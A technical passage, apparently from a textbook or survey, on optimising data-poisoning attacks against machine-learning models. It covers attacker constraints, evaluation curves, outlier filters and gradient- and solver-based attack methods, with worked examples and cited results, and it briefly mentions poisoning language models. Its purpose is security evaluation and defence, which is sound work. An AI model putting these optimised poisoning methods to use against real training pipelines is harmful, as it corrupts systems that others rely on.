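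Many published attacks add further restrictions. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, point out that in earlier work the attacker picks the labels of her samples at the start and then optimises only the features. With ten samples and two classes, this search covers only one of the 1,024 ways to assign the labels. An attacker who can only flip labels has a finite number of options, so a best attack always exists, but it can be hard to find because there are about $2 \times 10^{16}$ ways to flip ten labels out of 200.

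Some attackers can add content but not remove it. A malware author can insert instructions that never run, but removing instructions may disable the program. If the features count instructions, the constraint is $x' \ge x$ for every feature. In the Drebin study, Demontis and colleagues compare an attacker who can only add features to an app with one who can also remove features from its code. Neither can remove a permission, because the app would lose the functions that depend on it. The study concerns evasion, but poisoning samples that must still work as malware are subject to the same limits.

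For example, suppose a detector uses three features: a permission to send text messages, a call that reads the phone's identifier, and a call that reads the subscriber's identifier. The attacker's app has the first two, so its feature vector is (1, 1, 0).

| What the attacker may do | Vectors she can reach | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Only add features | (1,1,0), (1,1,1) | 2 |
| Add features, and remove calls from the code | the two above, (1,0,0), (1,0,1) | 4 |
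| Change anything | all vectors of three zeros and ones | 8 |

### A real object behind each vector

Most of these limits apply to feature vectors, but the attacker has to submit an actual app, email or picture. Finding a working object with a given feature vector is called the *inverse feature-mapping problem*, and it may have no solution.

For example, Frederickson and colleagues used Spambase, a public dataset of emails. It has a feature for each of 48 words, which records the percentage of an email's words that are that word. Frederickson and colleagues let each of these features range from 0 to 100, which is correct for one feature at a time. But the resulting box contains a vector in which each of the 48 words makes up 100% of the same email. Other features record the average and greatest length of the email's runs of capital letters, and the box contains vectors in which the average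 exceeds the greatest. No email can have these combinations of values, so an attack that uses them can't happen.

With software, the links between features are harder to write down. Demontis and colleagues explain that a call inserted into code that runs can have unwanted effects on the rest of the app. Android also checks apps as they run and closes one if, for example, a call receives a value of the wrong type. Changing many features without breaking the malware may therefore be very difficult. Demontis and colleagues define the modification space as a set of apps instead of a set of vectors, which excludes vectors that don't correspond to any app. This definition is safer but much harder to search, because an optimiser can't move between working programs in the small, continuous steps it can use for numbers within fixed limits.

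### Why a larger space means a stronger attack

Loosening any of these limits adds sets to $\Phi$ and takes none away. The worst-case damage then cannot fall. Suppose that $\Phi_1 \subseteq \Phi_2$, which means that every set of samples in $\Phi_1$ is also in $\Phi_2$, and that the objective and the attacker's knowledge stay the same. Then

$$\max_{\mathcal{D}_c' \in \Phi_2} \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}_c', \theta)\ \ge\ \max_{\mathcal{D}_c' \in \Phi_1} \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}_c', \theta)$$

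To prove this, let $\mathcal{D}_1$ be a set that reaches the maximum over $\Phi_1$. Since $\mathcal{D}_1$ also belongs to $\Phi_2$, an attacker with the larger space can choose it and get the same score, so her best score is at least as high.

The proof shows that an evaluator can safely include impossible samples in the space, since they can only overstate the worst case, but leaving out samples the attacker could make may hide it. Paudice and colleagues include impossible samples to make their search easier. They treat spam features, which are zeros and ones, as continuous numbers between 0 and 1, and round them at the end. The continuous space contains every vector of zeros and ones, so its true maximum is an upper bound on what the attacker can achieve, though the rounded attack may be weaker.

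The learner that reports a mean shows how much damage each limit allows. Let there be $n$ clean numbers with mean $\mu$, which here is an ordinary average and not the probability distribution used for the attacker's uncertainty. The attacker wants to raise the mean and may add up to $m$ numbers no larger than $u$, where $u$ is above $\mu$. Her best choice is to add $m$ copies of $u$. The new mean is $(n\mu + mu)/(n + m)$, and subtracting $\mu$ gives

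$$\text{shift} = \frac{m(u - \mu)}{n + m}$$

If eight clean numbers have a mean of 4, adding one sample at 10 shifts the mean by 0.67, and adding two shifts it by 1.2. If the upper limit rises to 20, two added samples can shift the mean by 3.2. Each set of allowed attacks contains the one before, and the maximum shift grows at each step.

A larger space does not always give a higher maximum, though. If the attacker may also add negative numbers, she has many new choices, but none of them helps her raise the mean, so the largest shift with two samples and an upper limit of 10 is still 1.2.

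The proof also doesn't show how fast the maximum grows. In this example, the shift increases linearly with $u$, but as the number of samples increases, it levels off and never exceeds $u - \mu$. For some classifiers, however, the damage stops growing once the box is wide enough.

Two spaces can also overlap without either containing the other, and then the proof can't rank them. For example, one attacker may add two numbers up to 10, while another may add a single number up to a higher limit. The first can shift the mean by up to 1.2, and the second by up to 1.11 if her limit is 14 or 1.78 if it is 20. An evaluator has to calculate both maxima to tell which attacker is more dangerous.

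The proof also applies only to the true maximum. A heuristic search can find a weaker attack in a larger space, as happened in one clustering experiment.

Without an upper limit, the attacker who wants to shift the mean has no best choice. A larger number always shifts the mean further, so the arg max is empty. The arg max is also empty if each number must be less than 10 rather than at most 10, because with two samples she can bring the shift as close to 1.2 as she likes but never reach it.

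Paudice and colleagues show that linear classifiers have the same problem, because the attacker can make the loss on an attack point as large as she likes by moving the point further out. In a two-dimensional example with 25 training samples in each class, they added one attack point and restricted it to a box with both coordinates between −4 and 4. The validation loss rose as the point moved away from the genuine data, and the best position for the attack was on the edge of the box. Every point on that edge is more than three standard deviations from the centre of either class. Without the box, the best point could lie infinitely far away. In such a case, the evaluator's choice of box largely determines the measured damage, so any report of the damage should state the box.

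### Security evaluation curves

Because the right limits are uncertain, a test at one attack strength reveals little. Biggio and Roli recommend a *security evaluation curve*, which plots a system's performance as attack strength increases from zero. In their hypothetical example, one of two classifiers is more accurate when there is no attack but loses accuracy faster as the attack gets stronger, so a designer who expects attacks may prefer the other.

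The horizontal axis shows one limit, such as the number of attack samples or the distance each may move, while the others stay fixed. Evaluators should choose the limit they are least sure about or that the attacker could most easily exceed. For a detector trained on files from honeypots, that is probably the number of samples. If every attack sample starts as working malware, it may be the number of features the attacker can change. As the chosen limit loosens, each set of allowed attacks contains the previous one, so the attacker's best score can't fall. If the measured damage does fall, either the search missed a better attack or the vertical axis shows something other than the attacker's objective, such as the error rate on new data.

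Biggio and Roli take a point on the curve to mean that if the attacker's changes stay within some amount $\varepsilon$, performance should not drop by more than $\delta$. This holds only to the extent that the search found the strongest attack at that point. A better search could find a stronger attack and lower the curve.

When two curves cross, the evaluator needs some way to choose between the models. Demontis and colleagues average the accuracy over all attack strengths from 1 to a maximum $M$, and use this average when they tune a classifier. The ranking can depend on $M$. Suppose that two models have the following accuracies:

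| | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 | Average to $M = 2$ | Average to $M = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 90% | 60% | 92.5% | 81.7% |
| Model B | 90% | 85% | 80% | 87.5% | 85.0% |

Model A looks better than model B if the test stops at strength 2, but worse if it goes one step further. The evaluator should therefore choose the range of strengths before seeing the results, based on what a real attacker could do. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically poison a large share of the data when it comes from sensors. Operators often buy many devices from the same few suppliers, so an attacker who can compromise one device can compromise many others with little extra effort.

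### Fraction or number

An axis that shows the amount of poisoned data can use either the number of attack samples or the *poisoning fraction*, which is their share of the final training set, clean and poisoned together. For the mean, the poisoning fraction is $m/(n + m)$, so the shift equals the fraction multiplied by $u - \mu$. With eight clean numbers, a mean of 4 and an upper limit of 10, the two axes compare as follows:

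| Attack samples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning fraction | 0% | 11% | 20% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Shift of the mean | 0 | 0.67 | 1.2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The damage flattens out when plotted against the number of poisoned samples, because each new sample makes up a smaller share of the data. The same results form a straight line when plotted against the poisoned fraction. A reader who sees only the first plot might wrongly conclude that the learner becomes more resistant as the attack grows.

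The fraction fully determines the damage to the mean once $u$ and $\mu$ are fixed. With 800 clean numbers instead of eight, two tens are only 0.25% of the data and shift the mean by 0.015. To shift it by 1.2, the attacker would need 200 tens. The fraction does not determine the damage in this way for every learner, and for large language models it is an open question whether the fraction or the number of attack samples matters more. The attacker's effort usually depends on the number, since she has to make and deliver each sample. If a report gives the size of the clean dataset and the number of attack samples, readers can calculate the fraction themselves.

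Published percentages also need checking, because some studies divide by the size of the clean dataset alone. Paudice and colleagues describe ten samples added to 200 as 5%, although they make up 4.8% of the final 210. The gap widens as the attack grows:

| Study | Clean samples | Attack samples | Percentage in the study | Poisoning fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues, artificial data | 80 | 20 | 20% | 20% |
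| Xiao and colleagues, PDF files | 300 | 75 | 20% | 20% |
| Paudice and colleagues, emails | 200 | 40 | 20% | 16.7% |

Paudice and colleagues would have needed 50 attack samples for a true poisoning fraction of 20%. If a study gives the poison as a share $r$ of the clean data, the poisoning fraction is $r/(1 + r)$.

### When a filter checks the data first

Many systems inspect training data before learning from it, for example with an outlier filter that discards samples unusually far from the others. Such filters can catch optimised attack samples, which tend to sit at the edge of what the attacker may do. Frederickson and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off between strength and detectability. If the box lies well inside the genuine data, the attack samples blend in but do little harm, whereas samples in a box that extends far beyond the data can do a lot of harm but may be removed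 by a simple filter.

An evaluator can treat a filter as a further limit on the attacker by removing from $\Phi$ every set that contains a sample the filter would discard. Suppose the learner that reports a mean ignores any new number above 7. The attacker's effective upper limit then falls from 10 to 7, and the largest shift with two samples falls from 1.2 to 0.6. The evaluator can instead leave $\Phi$ unchanged and run the filter as part of training. This gives the same maximum if the filter judges each sample on its own by a fixed rule and the attacker is free to add fewer than $m$ samples, because the attacker could have left out any sample the filter discards.

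Alternatively, the filter can enter the objective as a penalty. The attacker then maximises

$$\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}_c', \theta) - \beta\, \Lambda(\mathcal{D}_c')$$

where $\Lambda$ measures how conspicuous the samples are and $\beta$ sets how much she cares. For the mean, let $\Lambda$ be the average squared distance of her two numbers from the clean mean of 4, and let the box again end at 10. With $\beta = 0$, she adds two tens. With $\beta = 0.02$, her best choice is two nines, which shift the mean by 1.0. With $\beta = 0.05$, it is two sixes, for a shift of 0.4. The best attack is no longer on the edge of the box.

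Frederickson and colleagues use a penalty that is zero up to a certain distance from the nearest genuine sample and infinite beyond it. No attacker would accept an infinite penalty, so this is the same as a hard limit.

The hard limit suits an evaluator who knows the system's own filter. A gradual penalty better models an attacker who can only guess at the filter, but $\beta$ has no natural value, so the evaluator has to try several. The penalised score also mixes damage with conspicuousness, so reports should give the damage separately.

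Frederickson and colleagues measured the effect of a filter on a linear classifier trained on 50 points from two artificial classes. Without a filter, one attack point, less than 2% of the data, lowered the average accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. With a distance filter, the strongest attack that got through lowered it only to about 94%. These attacks took the type of filter into account, so the result is more informative than a test with an attack that ignores it, but it comes from a single two-dimensional problem.

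Paudice and colleagues experimented on real data with attacks designed without regard for filters. Their filter compared each new sample with a small set of trusted samples of the same class and discarded those that were too far away. At the level they call 20%, the attack raised a spam classifier's error rate from 11.2% to 19.5%, and the best filters brought it back to about 11%. On images of the digits 1 and 7, the attack raised the error rate from 3.7% to 39.1%, and most of the filters reduced it to between 7% and 8%.

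The 7% figure for the filtered digit classifier is the damage that remained from one attack whose designers had ignored the filter. It should not be taken as the worst case, because a stronger attack may exist among those the filter allows. The same experiments give reason to suspect this. Random label changes did less damage than the optimised samples when there was no filter, but they were harder to detect, and on the spam data they did more damage once the filter was in place. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues likewise report that existing defences for regression models, which predict numbers instead of classes, failed against attacks designed to be inconspicuous.

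Frederickson and colleagues warn that a very sensitive filter also rejects genuine data when that data changes, for example when a new kind of legitimate email appears. Paudice and colleagues note that their filter works only if the attacker has not tampered with the trusted samples. An evaluator who relies on such a filter places one more limit on $\Phi$, and must check that the attacker cannot change those samples.

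## Solving the problem for classifiers and regression models

After setting the objective, the attacker's knowledge and the limits, the evaluator still has to find the best attack. This took a line of algebra for the learner that reports a mean. It is harder for classifiers and regression models because most of them have no formula for the trained parameters.

### Why every candidate needs a training run

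An attacker who wants as many errors as possible has to solve

$$\max_{\mathcal{D}_c' \in \Phi(\mathcal{D}_c)} L(\mathcal{D}_{\text{val}}, w^\star) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad w^\star \in \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{w}\ \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{tr}} \cup \mathcal{D}_c',\, w)$$

This is the bilevel form of the generic objective. The outer problem, on the left, is the attacker's search for samples, and the inner problem, on the right, is training the model.

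Scoring each candidate set takes a new training run, so trying candidates blindly is infeasible. Even for a single 28-by-28 image whose pixels could each take only two values, there would be about $10^{236}$ candidates. Nudging each pixel of a given image in turn to find out how to improve it would take 785 training runs, one for the unchanged image and one for each of the 784 pixels. The practical methods calculate which direction to change the pixels in without the extra runs.

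The inner problem may also have several solutions, in which case the attacker's score depends on which one the learner returns. Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that the attacker then has to score her samples with the solution that training finds. Neural networks usually have many solutions, while ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights, always has exactly one.

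*Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) points out that bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all of them in a reasonable time. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) adds that the attacker's score in the outer problem is generally not concave, even when the inner problem is convex, meaning that training has no false minima. Without concavity, a search that keeps moving uphill may not reach the highest score.

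### One attack point worked by hand

The one-parameter regression model $y = wx$, a straight line through the origin, illustrates all of this. The clean data are the points (1, 1) and (2, 2), so training gives $w = 1$ and fits both points perfectly. The attacker adds one point $(x_c, -1)$, where she chooses $x_c$ but the value −1 is fixed.

Training minimises half the sum of the squared errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(w - 1)^2 + (2w - 2)^2 + (w x_c + 1)^2\right]$$

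At the minimum the derivative with respect to $w$ is zero, which gives

$$(5 + x_c^2)\,w - 5 + x_c = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = \frac{5 - x_c}{5 + x_c^2}$$

She scores her point by the loss on the two clean points, which also serve as the validation data. The mean of half their squared errors is $1.25(w - 1)^2$. The best choice of $x_c$ depends on the box it has to stay in:

| Box for $x_c$ | Best $x_c$ | Trained $w$ | Validation loss |
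|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | – | 1 | 0 |
| [0, 2] | 2 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| [0, 5] | 5 | 0 | 1.25 |
| [0, 20] | 10.48 | −0.05 | 1.37 |

In the first two boxes the best point is on the edge. In the third it is inside, at $5 + \sqrt{30} \approx 10.48$, so extending the box beyond 20 does not let the attacker raise the loss any further. A very distant point pulls the line towards itself, but a line from the origin to a distant point at height −1 is almost flat. As $x_c$ grows, $w$ therefore approaches 0 and the loss falls back towards 1.25. The loss is bounded only because the label is fixed at −1. If the attacker could also lower the label without limit, she could make the loss as large as she liked.

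Now let the box run from −20 to 20. An uphill search that takes small steps can end in three different places:

| Starting $x_c$ | Final $x_c$ | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | −0.48 | 0.003 |
| −3 | −20, the edge of the box | 1.10 |
| 1 | 10.48 | 1.37 |

Only the last of these is the optimal attack. An evaluator who ran one search from −0.7 would conclude that a single point can hardly hurt this model. Real problems have thousands of dimensions in which a search can get stuck, so evaluators should run several searches from different starting points and keep the best result.

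### Implicit differentiation

To climb, the attacker needs to know how the validation loss changes when she moves her point. The hand example has a formula for $w$ that she could differentiate, but most models don't. *Implicit differentiation* uses the condition that holds at the end of training instead. If she moves $x_c$ a little and the learner retrains, $w$ has to change in such a way that $(5 + x_c^2)w - 5 + x_c$ stays at zero. Differentiating this expression with respect to $x_c$, with $w$ as a function of $x_c$, gives

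$$2x_c w + 1 + (5 + x_c^2)\frac{dw}{dx_c} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{dw}{dx_c} = -\frac{1 + 2x_c w}{5 + x_c^2}$$

By the chain rule, the validation loss changes at the rate $2.5(w - 1)$ times this derivative. At $x_c = 2$, training gives $w = 1/3$, so $dw/dx_c$ is −0.26 and the loss rises at a rate of 0.43 per unit as $x_c$ moves to the right. Finding this rate takes only one training run. If the attacker moves her point by 0.43, to 2.43, the loss increases from 0.56 to 0.73. If her box ends at 2, the search puts the point back on the edge and stops.

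For a model with many parameters and an attack point with many features, the same steps give

$$\nabla_{x_c}\mathcal{A} = -\left(\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_{w}\mathcal{L}\right)\left(\nabla_{w}^2\mathcal{L}\right)^{-1}\nabla_{w}L$$

In the example, the three factors correspond to $1 + 2x_c w$, $5 + x_c^2$ and $2.5(w - 1)$. The first describes how moving the attack point changes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the parameters. The second is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The larger it is, the less the parameters shift in response to that change. The third describes how much the validation loss depends on each parameter.

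Biggio and colleagues used this approach for their attack on the SVM in 2012, and it became standard. The search usually starts from a copy of a training sample with its label flipped. Each step trains the model, computes the gradient, moves the sample along it, and returns the sample to the modification space if it has moved outside. This repeats until the score stops improving. The search keeps the labels fixed and usually moves one sample at a time, making several passes over the whole set, so it can miss attacks that require several samples to move together.

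Mei and Zhu's derivation for the SVM shows that moving a sample affects the trained weights only if the sample incurs hinge loss. A search that starts from a sample well on the correct side of the decision boundary therefore has a gradient of zero and never moves. Starting from a copy of the sample with its label flipped usually avoids this, because the model is likely to misclassify the copy.

Implicit differentiation requires a training loss that can be differentiated twice and a Hessian that can be inverted. Training also has to reach the minimum, because the derivation assumes that the gradient is zero there. Muñoz-González and colleagues warn that stopping a little early can make the attacker's gradient inaccurate. For a network with 450,000 parameters, the Hessian has about $2 \times 10^{11}$ entries, which take up 810 gigabytes at four bytes each. The *conjugate gradient* method avoids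 storing or inverting the matrix by solving a system of linear equations step by step, but training still has to reach the minimum.

### What attacks on whole training sets look like

Mei and Zhu applied implicit differentiation to the problem of an attacker who can alter every training sample. She minimises the distance from the trained weights to those of a target model, plus a penalty for the size of her changes. In the terms used here, her objective is minus that sum.

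In the first experiment, an SVM learned to separate better wines from worse ones, using 1,600 wines with 11 measured features. The attacker wanted it to look as though only alcohol content mattered, and she could change the features but not the labels. Effort was measured by the squared changes. The optimised attack reached the target weights with an effort of 370, while a simpler attack, which moved every sample just far enough for the target model to incur no loss on it, needed 515. The attack problem is convex in this setting, so a single search is enough.

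In the second experiment, the attacker wanted a spam filter based on logistic regression to ignore the word "credit". Setting the feature for that word to zero in all 4,601 emails achieves this with an effort of 390, while the optimised attack needed 232. It lowered the feature's value in spam and raised it in legitimate mail until the word no longer predicted whether an email was spam.

The third experiment shows how much the attack depends on the penalty. A straight line fitted to the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000 falls by 0.1 days a year. The attacker wants to hide this warming trend by changing the recorded numbers. For ordinary linear regression, Mei and Zhu can write the solution as a formula. If the penalty is the sum of the squared changes, the best attack tilts the whole record around 1950, taking five days off the first year and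 adding five to the last. If it is the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack alters a single year at one end of the record. With a slope of −0.1, their formula puts that change at about 172 days, compared with a total of 255 days for the tilt. Someone glancing at the data would notice an extra five and a half months of ice in one year, but would hardly notice the tilt.

### Differentiating back through training

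Neural networks rarely train to an exact minimum, so implicit differentiation suits them badly. An alternative treats training as a fixed number of steps and differentiates through those steps. In the example with $x_c = 2$, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 updates the parameter by

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - 0.1\,(9w_t - 3)$$

Differentiating each update with respect to $x_c$ gives a rule for the derivative $D_t = dw_t/dx_c$:

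$$D_{t+1} = 0.1\,D_t - 0.1\,(4w_t + 1)$$

Starting from $w_0 = 0$ and $D_0 = 0$, the two sequences run as follows:

| Training steps | $w$ | $dw/dx_c$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | −0.100 |
| 2 | 0.330 | −0.230 |
| 3 | 0.333 | −0.255 |
| at the minimum | 0.333 | −0.259 |

After three steps, the derivative is within 2% of the value from implicit differentiation. The number of steps needed depends on how fast the learner trains. With a step size of 0.01, three steps give a derivative of −0.031, about an eighth of the correct value. But if the real learner also stops after three such steps, −0.031 is the correct derivative for that learner.

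The calculation in the table carries the derivative forwards along with training. This needs a separate derivative for each value the attacker can change, and 60 images of 784 pixels each have 47,040 such values. *Reverse mode* starts from the validation loss and works back through the training steps, which yields all the derivatives in one pass. But it needs the parameters from every step, and storing them for a large network takes a lot of memory.

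Muñoz-González and colleagues avoid the storage with *back-gradient optimisation*, which starts from the final parameters and runs the training steps backwards to recover the earlier ones. This works only if the updates are reversible, as they are for plain gradient descent with a fixed step size. Running them backwards can magnify rounding errors. In the example, each forward step computes $0.1w + 0.3$, so each backward step multiplies any error in $w$ by ten.

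*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* compares how the methods' computing requirements grow. In the table, $d$ is the number of parameters, $T$ is the number of training steps, $p$ is the number of values the attacker can change, and $\kappa$ measures how much the curvature of the training loss varies between directions. Conjugate gradient and the direct formula both need enough training steps to reach the minimum of the training loss.

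| Method | Time grows with | Memory grows with | Must training reach the minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit, inverting the Hessian | $d^3$ | $d^2$ | yes |
| Implicit, with conjugate gradient | $(T + \sqrt{\kappa})\,d$ | $p + d$ | yes |
| Reverse mode, storing every step | $Td$ | $p + Td$ | no |
| Forward mode | $pTd$ | $pd$ | no |

Muñoz-González and colleagues used 200 steps for a small neural network, 100 for logistic regression on emails and malware, and 60 for logistic regression on digits. The network was less vulnerable than the linear classifiers on the email data, but about as vulnerable on the malware data.

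### Attacks on deep networks

The first attack of this kind on a complete deep network used ten optimised images, which barely affected a convolutional network trained to recognise digits. The network had more than 450,000 parameters and was trained on 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6. Ten images optimised against logistic regression raised that model's error rate from 2% to 4.3%, while ten randomly mislabelled images raised it only to 2.1%. Muñoz-González and colleagues concluded that deep networks seemed more resilient, at least when less than 1% of the data was poisoned.

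A later method, Gradient Cancelling, first looks for parameters with which the model performs badly, and then for poisoned data on which those parameters minimise the training loss. This avoids differentiating through training, but it works only if training reaches those parameters.

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom and colleagues, 2025) returned to the direct approach and obtained much stronger attacks. A *metagradient* is the gradient of a training run's final result with respect to choices made before the run, such as the training data. The researchers trained an image classifier for 12 passes over 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 10,000 more for validation and 10,000 for testing. Without an attack, its test accuracy was 92.4%. The attacker could corrupt 1,000 of the training images (2.5%) and optimised them to raise the validation loss.

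| Attack on 1,000 of the 40,000 images | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gradient Cancelling | falls by less than 1% |
| Metagradients | falls from 92.4% to 78% |

The error rate nearly tripled, from 7.6% to 22%. A single-layer network trained on clean data has an error rate of 17%, so the poisoned classifier did worse than a far simpler model. An evaluator who had tested only Gradient Cancelling, which the paper calls the strongest earlier attack, would have judged this classifier almost immune to poisoning.

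The result shows that the resilience seen in 2017 is not a general property of deep networks. It doesn't establish why the 2017 attack on a deep network failed, because the later attack had a larger share of the data, 40 times as many training images, a different network and a different way of computing the gradient.

Metagradients also have a drawback, because the researchers first had to alter the learning algorithm so that the outcome of training responds smoothly to small changes in the data. An evaluator whose real system trains differently has to retrain that system on the poisoned images and measure the damage. The experiment covers one training procedure on one dataset of small photographs, and it provides little information about the average damage an attacker could do to a large language model.

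### Handing both levels to a solver

For linear regression, the condition that holds at the end of training is a simple set of equations. The evaluator can add these equations to the outer problem as constraints and let a general-purpose solver choose the attack samples and the model's weights together. The hand example then becomes

$$\max_{x_c,\, w}\ 1.25(w - 1)^2 \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad (5 + x_c^2)\,w = 5 - x_c$$

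with $x_c$ in its box. There is now only one level, and no training run inside it. For ridge regression the equations hold exactly at the trained weights, so the rewriting loses nothing.

*Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization* (Şuvak, Anjos and colleagues, 2021) uses a commercial solver on this single-level problem, choosing the attack samples all at once or in batches. According to *Generating Poisoning Attacks Against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025), these attacks were stronger than the best earlier gradient-based ones in almost all cases.

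The single-level problem is still hard because its constraints multiply the attacker's variables by the model's weights, as in $x_c^2 w$, so it can have many local maxima. Solvers also work better when every variable is bounded. Training doesn't bound the weights, so Guedes-Ayala and colleagues derive bounds from the clean data and the number of attack samples.

Many datasets contain categories, such as the neighbourhood of a house, which a regression model stores as a row of zeros with a single one. Earlier attacks either left the categories unchanged or treated the zeros and ones as continuous numbers and rounded them afterwards. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues instead model them exactly, as choices of one category out of several.

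A state-of-the-art solver could find the guaranteed best attack under the exact optimisation model only for toy problems with one attack sample and at most two features of each type. It already had difficulty with three attack samples. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues therefore alternate between two steps. A solver first finds a locally best choice of the numerical features. The algorithm then goes through the attack samples, switches each one's categories to those that push the model's prediction furthest up or down, and keeps the change if the attack gets stronger.

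They tested this on house prices, with 35 numerical and 19 categorical features, and on healthcare data, with 3 and 38. Each model learned from 300 clean samples, and the attacker added between 4% and 20% of that number. The table gives the mean squared error on new house-price data, averaged over ten runs with all the features:

| Added samples, relative to clean data | Numerical features only (Şuvak and colleagues) | Categories as well (Guedes-Ayala and colleagues) | Increase |
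|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.0118 | 0.0125 | 5.2% |
| 12% | 0.0191 | 0.0201 | 5.5% |
| 20% | 0.0290 | 0.0304 | 4.6% |

On the healthcare data the gain never exceeded 4%. The stronger attacks took up to about 50% longer on the house-price data, roughly 1,300 seconds compared with 900 at the highest level.

Part of the gain comes from how the attack samples are added. Şuvak and colleagues' batch method optimises each batch before adding the next, so it optimises early samples without accounting for later ones. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues instead put all the samples into the data from the start and then improved them batch by batch. This raised the error on the house-price training data by up to 7.8%, even without changing the categories. The damage depends on how the samples combine, as it does with the poison sets for language models.

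These attacks are not guaranteed to be the strongest possible. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues say they don't know how far theirs fall short of the optimum. Other methods certify an upper limit on the damage, which helps in judging whether a test has shown the worst case.

### A shortcut for linear classifiers

Cinà, Vascon and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, asked whether poisoning linear classifiers requires bilevel optimisation. Their heuristic never trains the model. It picks one class, finds where samples of that class are most crowded, and places attack samples there, labelled as another class. It needs some data from the same source as the training data, but not the training data itself or the model's parameters.

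To save more time, it builds each attack sample as a weighted mixture of a few real ones and optimises only the weights. This reduces the number of values to optimise per sample from 784 pixels to 15 weights for digits, and from 3,072 pixel values to 30 weights for the photographs in CIFAR-10.

The idea looks wrong at first. In a two-dimensional example, Cinà and colleagues show that the validation loss is highest when the attack point lies far away from the data, while the heuristic puts it in the middle of a class. They nevertheless found that it lowered the accuracy of SVMs and logistic regression about as much as the bilevel attacks did, and sometimes more when the model was weakly regularised. They tested pairs of digits with 400 training images and pairs of CIFAR-10 classes with 300, averaged over five runs. The times below are for a poisoning fraction of 20% and the more strongly regularised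 models:

| Model and task | Bilevel attack | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, digits 4 and 0 | 123 s | 11 s |
| Logistic regression, digits 4 and 0 | 261 s | 11 s |
| SVM, frogs and ships | 116 s | 7 s |
| Logistic regression, frogs and ships | 16,851 s | 9 s |

In the last row, the heuristic takes nine seconds to do what takes the bilevel attack nearly five hours.

Cinà and colleagues also tried the heuristic on a three-class SVM, once with the digits 9, 4 and 0 and once with 3, 7 and 5, using 400 training images each time. They compared it with random label changes because the bilevel attack they had used for the SVM can handle only two classes. The heuristic did more damage than the random changes, and the damage was again greater for the weakly regularised model.

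When a heuristic beats a supposedly optimal attack, the evaluator has reason to suspect the search. The bilevel problem allows any point in the box, including the points the heuristic chose, so its true maximum validation loss is at least as high as the heuristic's. Either the search got stuck at a local maximum, or the attack with the higher validation loss caused fewer errors on new data. The results don't show which happened. The heuristic takes seconds, so an evaluator can run it alongside any bilevel attack on a linear model and use its samples as starting points for the search.

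The shortcut is less general because it can only be used to lower overall accuracy, not to pursue a specific goal such as getting 8s classified as 3s without affecting other digits. It also doesn't take the model into account, and Cinà and colleagues leave extending it to non-linear classifiers for future work.

### When the learner re-tunes its regularisation

All the attacks so far assume that the learner's *hyperparameters*, the settings chosen before training, stay the same whatever the attacker does. One of them is the strength $\lambda$ of the penalty on large weights. But many real learners choose $\lambda$ by trying several values and keeping the one that does best on validation data, and poisoning the training data may change which value they choose.

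Adding the penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$ to the training loss in the hand example changes the trained parameter to

$$w = \frac{5 - x_c}{5 + \lambda + x_c^2}$$

An attacker who assumes that $\lambda$ stays at zero places her point at 10.48 and expects a loss of 1.37. With her point there, $w$ is slightly negative, and a larger $\lambda$ pulls it up towards zero. If the learner re-tunes $\lambda$ on the two clean points, it therefore chooses a very large $\lambda$, and the loss falls to about 1.25. This is the most she can achieve against a learner that re-tunes, and $x_c = 5$ is enough to reach it. By ignoring re-tuning, she overestimates the damage and places her point further out than she needs to.

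The effect in this example is small. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, found a much larger one for logistic regression. They add the learner's choice of $\lambda$ to the outer problem:

$$\min_{\lambda}\ \max_{\mathcal{D}_c' \in \Phi(\mathcal{D}_c)} L(\mathcal{D}_{\text{val}}, w^\star) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad w^\star \in \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{w}\ \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{tr}} \cup \mathcal{D}_c',\, \lambda,\, w)$$

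The attacker moves her samples to raise the validation loss while the learner adjusts $\lambda$ to lower it. The algorithm updates both at each step, using gradients found by differentiating back through training, and looks for a point where neither side can improve with a small change.

In the formula, the learner fixes $\lambda$ before the attacker moves. A learner that re-tunes $\lambda$ after the poisoning can react to it, so its worst case is at most the formula's value. In the hand example, the two values are equal.

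The experiments used three tasks with two classes each: the digits 0 and 8, T-shirts and pullovers, and photographs of dogs and fish. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared four ways of setting $\lambda$, with poisoning fractions up to more than 15%:

| How the learner sets $\lambda$ | Error without an attack | Error as poisoning increases |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, very small | low | rises a lot |
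| Fixed at the best value for clean data | low | rises a lot |
| Fixed, very large | clearly higher | rises only slightly |
| Re-tuned on trusted data | low | rises much less, then levels off |

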